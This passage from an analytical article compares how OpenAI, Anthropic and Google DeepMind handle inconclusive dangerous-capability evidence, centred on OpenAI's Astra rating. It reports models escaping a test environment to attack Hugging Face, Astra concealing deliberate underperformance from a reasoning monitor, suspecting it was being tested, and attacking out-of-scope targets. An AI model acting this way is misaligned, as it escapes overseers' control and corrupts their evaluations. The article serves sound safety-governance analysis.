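OpenAI has since published parts of its new approach separately. In late September, it wrote that it was working on a framework for safety cases, or structured arguments about a system's risk. It called them an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that, by 18 November, a model needed to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The post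 describes no replacement for the April 2025 thresholds and says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

Requiring a review before each stage puts more of the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. If the evidence is incomplete, the model stays at its current stage. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a similar principle for the whole industry, under which developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal is addressed to other companies and would not settle how OpenAI should rate a model under its present rules.

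### Anthropic's earlier rule on the burden of proof

Anthropic used to have the clearest rule for incomplete evidence. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model that stood out in the preliminary assessment needed a comprehensive one. Testers then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This meant allowing for the improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning that they could reasonably expect after release. If they couldn't show this, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

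This reverses the usual burden of proof. People who want to keep the lighter safeguards have to show that the model is far enough below the threshold, and nobody has to prove that it is dangerous. The rule suits tests in which a model's failure is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success would be.

In the invented benchmark example, a weak early result left a 3% chance that the model was above the threshold, while a strong one left a 60% chance. If testing had ended there and "unlikely" meant less than 1%, Anthropic's rule would have required stronger safeguards after either result. OpenAI's clause on models that appear likely to cross the threshold would have applied only after the strong one. But Anthropic did not put a number on "unlikely", so its staff still had to decide how much doubt was acceptable.

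If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it moved the model from AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards to ASL-3, which includes protection against persistent misuse attempts and theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic also promised a follow-up assessment to check that the model did not need ASL-4. This was a sensible precaution, because a team that cannot place a model below one threshold may not know how far above it the model is. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it would take interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model could stay under ASL-2 if its abilities were far enough from the thresholds, so a later assessment that showed this would remove the reason for the stricter treatment.

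Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. To rule this out, Anthropic considered it sufficient to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This was easier to test, and a model that failed at those tasks would almost certainly fail as a researcher too. Once models could do them, Anthropic would have to start testing for the full threshold.

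Version 2.2 had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for cyberattacks, so Anthropic could not have applied the rule to a finding like OpenAI's first one on Astra. For cyberattacks, Anthropic promised only to keep assessing the risk, with tests before or after release.

The rule also becomes less useful as tests get easier for new models. When every new model gets nearly full marks, testers can't show that any of them is below the threshold, so they all receive the stricter treatment. That may be the safe choice, but the rating then reflects the limits of the tests more than the differences between models.

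### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and had updated it four more times by July. Version 3.4 (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations keep the burden of proof on developers, who should make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. But Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following all of them unless it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

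Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is plausible, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others to pause first.

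The policy is now also less specific about tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot say in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A "strong argument" can include evidence that nobody has thought of yet, but Anthropic points out that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

The new threshold for automated research shows how the standard of evidence has changed. Anthropic will consider it met if it determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Progress has accelerated enough if its rate doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as the earlier trend would have produced in two. For example, if researchers normally made training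 nine times more effective in a year, they would have to make it 81 times more effective in a year to double the rate.

Under version 2.2, doubt about whether a model was below the threshold was enough to trigger stronger safeguards, but the first of these new tests requires Anthropic to determine that the model is above it. The acceleration test is more cautious, because Anthropic only has to expect the doubling and find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. Even so, an inconclusive result no longer automatically triggers stronger safeguards, as it did in 2025.

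In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judges on balance that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice. It leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports, which describe its models' abilities, the threats they could pose and the protections in place, and estimate the remaining risk. The company aims to have credible outside experts review the reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's update log.

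The August 2026 Risk Report shows how this system treats an inconclusive capability result. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The 2025 rule would instead have pushed the company towards stronger safeguards once its tests could no longer clear a model.

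A risk estimate can also change without any model becoming more capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's protections against biological weapons that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it also revised its earlier estimate of that risk upward, according to ai.rud.is. A capability rating would have stayed the same. Readers therefore cannot compare "low" in a Risk Report with "High" in OpenAI's framework, because Anthropic's term describes the danger that remains after safeguards, while OpenAI's describes what the model can do without them.

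The reports do give outsiders more to examine. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he was sceptical of them at first but came to value the August report for its alarming details, many of which Anthropic did not have to reveal. His approval depends on the company not leaving out the worst.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protections. ("Critical" here does not correspond to OpenAI's upper level.) Under the February 2025 version, the company runs early warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold below the Critical Capability Level. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach that level before the next round of tests.

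The alert threshold should be further below the dangerous level if models improve quickly or the developer takes a long time to respond. Suppose 80 points on a test mark the dangerous level and models gain up to 10 points between rounds of testing. With an alert threshold of 70, a model that scores 69 in one round can score at most 79 in the next, so it triggers the alert before it reaches 80. But if the developer needs another full round to build safeguards, the model could pass 80 before they are ready. A threshold of 60 would leave enough time. If attackers are likely to get 5 points more out of the model than the testers do, the threshold should be 55.

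The buffer fails if a model improves faster than the developer expected. Google DeepMind therefore allows for more frequent tests or a lower alert threshold when progress speeds up.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level, with outside experts if necessary, and writes a response plan for its internal safety councils to review. The plan may pause deployment or further development if the available protections are inadequate. If the model is still far from the dangerous level, the plan may call only for more testing.

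An alert is thus weaker evidence than a score above one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds, which suggests that a model may already have reached the capability level in question. Announcing an alert does not amount to reporting that a model is dangerous, and the announcement was not a mistake if closer assessment finds the model below that level. Alerts give developers more time to respond. OpenAI's clause on forecasts serves a similar purpose, but it leaves staff to decide when a forecast is strong enough, whereas an alert threshold sets a specific score.

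### The rules compared

| | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Not assigned; reviewers weigh all the evidence | On those who think the model is below the threshold | On developers, but partly as a recommendation to the industry | Not assigned; an alert leads to a closer assessment |
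| Trigger for a provisional rating | The model appears likely to cross; in past practice, OpenAI could not rule it out | Testers cannot show that the model is far enough below | No general trigger; expected acceleration can be enough for automated research | A score at the alert threshold |
| Who decides | Leadership, on the panel's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports | Internal safety councils |
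| What follows | Work on safeguards; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI specifies them | ASL-3 safeguards and a check for ASL-4 | Planned protections and an estimate in the Risk Report | A response plan, which may include a hold |
| How the rating is lifted | No set procedure | A later assessment places the model far enough below | A later Risk Report revises the estimate | The closer assessment places the model below the dangerous level |

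The bottom row is the least developed part of all these rules. The companies wrote far more about how a model is placed under stricter treatment than about how it is released from it. Outsiders would more easily trust a developer's decision to withdraw a provisional rating if the developer had set the standard for withdrawal beforehand.

### Where the rules leave room for discretion

Other companies also leave much to their own judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard can't fully explain the low scores.

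All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. This also leaves the meaning of "cannot rule out" unclear, because a reviewer who doesn't know how much risk is acceptable can't know how small the remaining chance has to be.

Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI is clearer than most about who decides, since it names its leadership. Independent checks were even rarer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was the main exception.

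Stelling and colleagues found that several companies also measure risk relative to what their rivals do, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than simply letting OpenAI match its competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

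The study measured written commitments rather than conduct. A company may act more cautiously than its vague framework requires, or ignore a precise one. Anthropic's score also predates version 3 of its framework. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a developer that fixed every test in 2023 would now be using tests that its models pass easily. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical when the science is uncertain.

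However, discretion makes it hard to hold a company to its rules. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never states how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the promise to have them commits it to little. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one and then carrying on.

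## OpenAI's Astra, from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed rating

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded under these rules that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It announced this the next day, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September.

### What OpenAI claimed on 7 August

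OpenAI announced that its latest internal tests showed significant advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to complete programming tasks with little supervision. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It said Astra's results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", but did not claim that Astra had met either of the two alternative conditions in its definition of Critical.

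OpenAI was still benchmarking and assessing Astra. It also planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model, and to advise outside testers on running the riskier experiments safely.

OpenAI published almost none of the evidence. It gave no scores and did not name the benchmarks, say how many experts took part or describe what they had assessed. It also did not say which alternative it was worried about or how likely it thought a crossing was. Secrecy about attack methods explains only part of this, because a benchmark's name and score give attackers very little, and OpenAI published both on 1 September.

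Some press reports said OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical before it had done so. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* opened by stating that OpenAI had assessed Astra's cyber capabilities as "critical", although the article later gave the correct wording. On 18 August, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. In its own post that day, OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI confirmed the rating two weeks later, but the earlier misreporting made it look as though its assessment had not changed.

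OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements, but other reports exaggerated the pause. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) stated that OpenAI had paused development of Astra. Park (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra hit a wall its own safety system built*, wrote that OpenAI had halted internal development and shelved the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) accurately reported on 10 August that OpenAI had paused some portions of the work and still intended to release the model. The release began 27 days after the announcement.

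### What OpenAI restricted, and why

Days before OpenAI announced its finding on Astra, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and another unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said Astra played no part in the attack.

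OpenAI imposed the first restrictions in direct response to the Hugging Face incident. It immediately paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload (a training run, test or other computing job) to decide whether it could safely resume.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused this training, including some of Astra's, after the Hugging Face incident to secure its training systems. By this account, the pause, which became the best-known part of the slowdown, was not a response to the provisional rating. OpenAI gave no dates for the two weeks in either post.

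Under the provisional rating, OpenAI paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter requirements for isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, and encryption and other protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also extended its monitoring requirement from reinforcement learning and tests to all use of Astra with tools. The company estimated that monitoring took about 20% of the computing power used by the work it covered.

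On 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, which was sensible because it needed that work to decide whether the rest could resume.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the release, describes further controls on internal use. Astra models had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them. OpenAI initially restricted their use, then made them more widely available inside the company as coding agents.

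Two of the delays can't be assigned to one cause. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two-week pause ended. In its 18 August post, it said that the Hugging Face incident and the evidence on Astra had both added urgency to its work on safeguards. It restarted the run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs.

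A spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, that the release was some weeks late because OpenAI had paused everything after Hugging Face and then taken extra time on safety. The provisional rating can therefore explain at most part of the delay.

On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini, but its post of the same day described restrictions that began immediately after the attack. These statements could both be true if OpenAI was already planning stronger safeguards and the attack made it act sooner. Even so, the slowdown as a whole is poor evidence of what OpenAI does when it cannot rule out a capability level, and the restrictions specific to Astra are better evidence.

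### What the further tests added

By 1 September, OpenAI had results it was willing to publish. The most striking was a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. The benchmark contains 41 flaws in a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the change that fixed it. It gets partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if any of its five attempts gains control of the program.

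Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but the company suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded instead with a different known flaw that it recalled from its training. This still took skill, but the score overstated how well Astra could handle an unfamiliar flaw. OpenAI nevertheless listed the score among the model's main achievements in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

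OpenAI built an internal version of ExploitBench to reduce the chance that Astra would remember the flaws from its training data. This version uses 20 serious flaws disclosed from June to August 2026, after Astra's training data ends, so OpenAI probably completed it after the first announcement. Forlini mistakenly described ExploitBench itself as OpenAI's own test with 20 flaws.

On the newer set, Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. noze's launch commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so memorization can't explain those successes.

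The drop from 100% to 39% can't all be attributed to contamination, because much of it could come from a difference in scoring. ExploitBench counts the best result from five attempts, while the newer score is probably an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 is not a whole number. A model that succeeded in 39% of its attempts on every task would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time, though this is only a rough guide because real tasks vary in difficulty. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set is more informative.

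Astra also outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on other benchmarks in the OpenAI system card. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, and it uses privately written programs to avoid contamination. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. On Sandbox Bench, an internal test with 22 targets, Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. The targets resemble software that OpenAI uses in its own systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI says it does not rely on this software alone for security.

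ExploitGym is a harder benchmark of 869 tasks that gives no credit for partial progress. To succeed, a model must exploit the intended flaw, which rules out the kind of substitution that Astra made on ExploitBench. According to noze, Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.3%. Together these benchmarks show a large advance, but outscoring the previous model does not mean that a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

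The expert-led tests came closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents.

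In the browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Without this second step, OpenAI would have counted a success against an easier target as one against the hardened browser. In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

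These results were much stronger evidence than a high benchmark score. But OpenAI did not date the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it had any of the expert results by 6 August. Its statement that day mentioned expert assessments, which might have been early versions of the same work or something much less conclusive.

Irregular, an outside security firm that tests AI models, got more mixed results. It ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one flaw in a widely used database system that was still present in the latest version. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

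Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser and operating system results. The two teams may have used different targets, allowed different amounts of computing power or disagreed about what counts as fully hardened. Irregular's result does not refute OpenAI's, but only OpenAI has published evidence that Astra succeeded against fully hardened systems. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check them, but withheld the product names because many users may not have installed fixes.

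### Which half of the Critical definition the results support

The first half of the definition concerns unknown flaws in many hardened systems, and the second concerns new kinds of attack.

| Evidence | Half it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on ExploitBench | First, but only the ability to write exploits | Whether Astra can find unknown flaws |
| Internal set of 20 newer flaws | First, mainly through the two zero-days | Whether success against one browser component carries over to complete systems |
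| Expert-led browser and operating system tests | First, most directly | How many other hardened systems Astra could break into |
| Irregular's 226 challenges | First | Whether Astra can defeat fully hardened targets |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios | Second, indirectly | Whether Astra can devise new strategies against hardened targets |

The last row refers to CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 multi-step offensive tasks. Astra solved nine of them at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average. This shows it can sustain a long operation, but the published summary doesn't establish that its methods were new.

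OpenAI did not say outright which half Astra had met, but its 1 September description closely follows the first. OpenAI wrote that with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The strongest published evidence also supports the first half.

The word "many" is the least supported part of the finding. OpenAI described successes against two kinds of hardened software, a browser and an operating system. The system card gives these only as examples, so the company may have tested others. It may also have counted the machines that run the software, in which case two widely used products would be enough. OpenAI did not explain how it counted, and a strict reviewer could reasonably ask for more targets before concluding that Astra had crossed the threshold.

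The definition of Critical leaves some doubt about whether Astra fully qualifies, but a reviewer would struggle to argue that it fell below the threshold. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in real products and had broken into a fully protected browser without expert guidance, so treating it as Critical was the safer decision.

### The dispute over the halt clause

Some of Astra's training continued in August, although OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of Critical models until the company has specified safeguards.

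Forlini read the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development once a model reached Critical, to give it time to work out further protections. On 7 August, Axios described a weaker duty, reporting that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required" by the framework.

OpenAI did not discuss the clause in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September. It presented the new controls as a way to carry out "further development of this model" safely and securely. When it confirmed the rating, it said Critical status required stronger safeguards during development and before release. On this account, work could continue as long as the safeguards were in place. The framework's general rule for Critical models, which doesn't mention a halt, supports this reading.

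Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends partly on when the clause took effect. If only a formal finding could trigger it, the duty to halt began on 1 September at the earliest. By then, OpenAI had already judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so the clause would never have restricted the model.

If a possible Critical rating was enough, OpenAI had to halt development on 6 or 7 August unless it had already specified the necessary safeguards. It published a list of controls on 7 August that might count, but the list was short and general. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the previous weeks, but it didn't say when it had settled them or whether they met the Critical standard. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI complied with the stricter reading.

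OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It cited the new security requirements as the reason, so it had not been waiting for a final rating. This is consistent with the company's view that safeguards determine when work can continue.

OpenAI's approach dealt with the most immediate dangers. Running a model only in isolated, monitored environments makes it less likely to escape or be stolen, whatever its final rating. A full halt would also have prevented the model from becoming more capable while the company was still learning what it could do. Pausing individual workloads doesn't prevent that, because any training that meets the security requirements can still improve the model.

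The more lenient reading also gives a developer a reason to delay its formal finding. The halt does not apply while the rating is provisional, so the company can use that time to prepare safeguards that make the halt unnecessary. OpenAI doesn't appear to have delayed for this purpose, since it confirmed the rating in less than four weeks and built a new benchmark in that time. But another company could adopt the same reading and take much longer. A clause stating whether "cannot rule out" triggers the halt would remove this incentive.

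### What was still unfinished at release

OpenAI released Astra without giving most users its full cyber capabilities. According to Forlini, a small group that the company called alpha testers got them first, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not name the organisations. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders, after watching how the first group used the model.

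In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove a flaw was real, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company accepted that its safeguards would block some legitimate security work. The confirmed Critical rating led OpenAI to partially withhold Astra, although it judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

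These limits depend on safeguards that OpenAI was still testing. Without the additional filters, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber-misuse jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms attacked the model with its filters on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get help with exploits. The company added protections against them and planned to keep searching after release.

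The biology rating was also provisional. Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of four tests for the High level, two of which OpenAI thought might have become too easy. As a precaution, the company treated the model as High, and it wrote in its system card that laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

OpenAI found another problem that matters more for low ratings than for high ones. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding deliberate underperformance when instructed to do so. In one test, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to detect such behaviour reliably. This weakens the company's finding that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement, although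 OpenAI has not shown that the model underperforms without being told to. The browser result is unaffected, because a model cannot fake a working exploit by performing badly.

Outside testers had little time with the model. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, had three days. In up to about half of Apollo's test runs, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested, so Apollo did not consider the low rate of bad behaviour substantial evidence in either direction. AISI could not complete its planned tests of how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks with tools.

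OpenAI continued to revise the system card after the launch. On 9 September, it added a warning that an absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra would behave reliably elsewhere. On 22 September, it corrected health scores affected by a configuration error and added results from updated alignment tests. A week later, it added information about dots, a new product that uses Astra for always-on agents. None of the changes OpenAI listed altered the Critical rating.

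By Astra's launch, AISI had also found that the model sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task during difficult cybersecurity exercises. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in two of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. AISI did not yet know whether Astra did this because it had recognised that the targets were simulated, and was running further experiments.

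## Other provisional ratings and what later evidence showed

By the time OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, developers had been acting on provisional ratings for more than a year. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released four models before settling whether each had crossed a threshold. All four reached users with extra safeguards, so a provisional rating does not have to prevent a release. At a level such as OpenAI's High, a developer can release a model on schedule if the better protection required for release is ready.

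### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards in its policy. It had not yet determined whether the model needed them, because it was still unsure how much Opus 4 could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had already tested the model a good deal. Its *System card* (2025) covers trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and several sets of virology questions. Anthropic could not rule out from these tests that the model needed ASL-3, although it did rule out the need for ASL-4. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, so Anthropic could still clear some new models with its tests.

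Under its own rule on the burden of proof, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to any release it made while the question was open, although it presented the decision as a precaution that its policy allowed. It could avoid a delay because it had started work on the safeguards early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting them in place for future models after deciding that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

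The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check prompts and replies as the model runs and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. Anthropic designed them to block long, detailed assistance and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. It also introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are a large file, so this limit makes them harder to steal unnoticed.

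Anthropic promised to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. It does not appear to have announced a finding either way. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters began the month ASL-3 took effect, so the provisional rating gave less protection than it seemed to. The gap affected 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web.

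By August 2026, Anthropic had also changed a separate threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company reported that its models may give such actors significant help but do not meet the new definition. A company can thus close an open question by changing the threshold, although this change does not settle the older question about Opus 4.

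### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software to complete tasks for a user. The company treated it as High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

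OpenAI's reason was that its previous models had already been close to High, and it believed that small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. This precaution is sensible because a developer that compares each new model only with the last one might never see a jump large enough to worry about, even as its models pass the dangerous level.

The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Its score on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols was the highest so far but still below the median expert's. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which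 favoured the agent.

Some of SecureBio's other results were unreliable for a different reason. During testing, the agent stopped working through long chains of searches and code and began answering after a single short step. Its scores then fell below o3's, but those scores are little evidence of what the agent could do when it was working normally.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity and biosafety experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that rarely refused. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and expected it to be particularly useful to graduate students and to researchers with laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. This evidence was worrying, but much of it concerned trained users, whereas OpenAI's threshold is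 about novices. Nobody had measured what novices could do with the agent in a real laboratory.

*Risky Business*, published by NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the higher rating without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of the system card, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls that High requires. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to meet it.

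OpenAI has since made this rating, originally a close call about one product, the default for its frontier models. In August 2025, it treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and it did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Astra's biology rating was still precautionary that September. More than a year after the original rating, OpenAI has neither confirmed nor withdrawn it.

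### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think two weeks after ChatGPT agent. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google had not decided whether the model had also reached the Critical Capability Level, at which a model's help substantially increases the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties.

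Coverage in The Decoder blurred this distinction. It said the model had crossed "a critical threshold in some risk areas" and described the alert threshold as the ability to significantly help low-resourced actors. That description is close to Google's definition of the level that Google had not yet assessed.

Expert judgement mattered more than benchmark scores in this case. Google had eight internal and seven external experts work through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and judged that at some stages it helped substantially more than web searches. But in Google's other tests, the model did not consistently get past all the most difficult steps. Outside testers, who had only interim results, found that its answers were sometimes specific enough to act on but occasionally contained errors that only an expert would notice.

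Google released the model with filters, usage limits and monitoring that included human review. Its internal safety council reviewed the case for these protections before launch. Google argued that developing such a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, which gives monitors repeated chances to notice the attempt.

In November 2025, Google reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the Critical Capability Level, which would make the provisional rating a false alarm.

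This finding is hard to weigh because Google did not describe the analysis or say which definition of the level it used. Google had revised its framework in September, and under the new definition a model reaches the level if its help would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". If Google judged Deep Think by that definition rather than the August one, the model could have met the original standard and still been cleared.

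The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, gives some idea of how much the revision mattered. It did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on a set of laboratory biology questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think on one part. Yet under the new framework it did not reach even the alert threshold for these weapons, which Deep Think had reached under the old one. Google kept its safeguards in place anyway, but it considers the new framework better calibrated to real-world harm. It may be right, since testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time and rarely gave them much new information.

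Google's cybersecurity alerts are easier to assess. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold, but Google placed all three below the capability level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older test set, so that set could hardly show that the model was below the capability level. On a newer and harder set, it completed none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. A developer can resolve a provisional rating much more convincingly if it has a harder test ready when a model solves nearly all of the old one.

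### GPT-5.3-Codex

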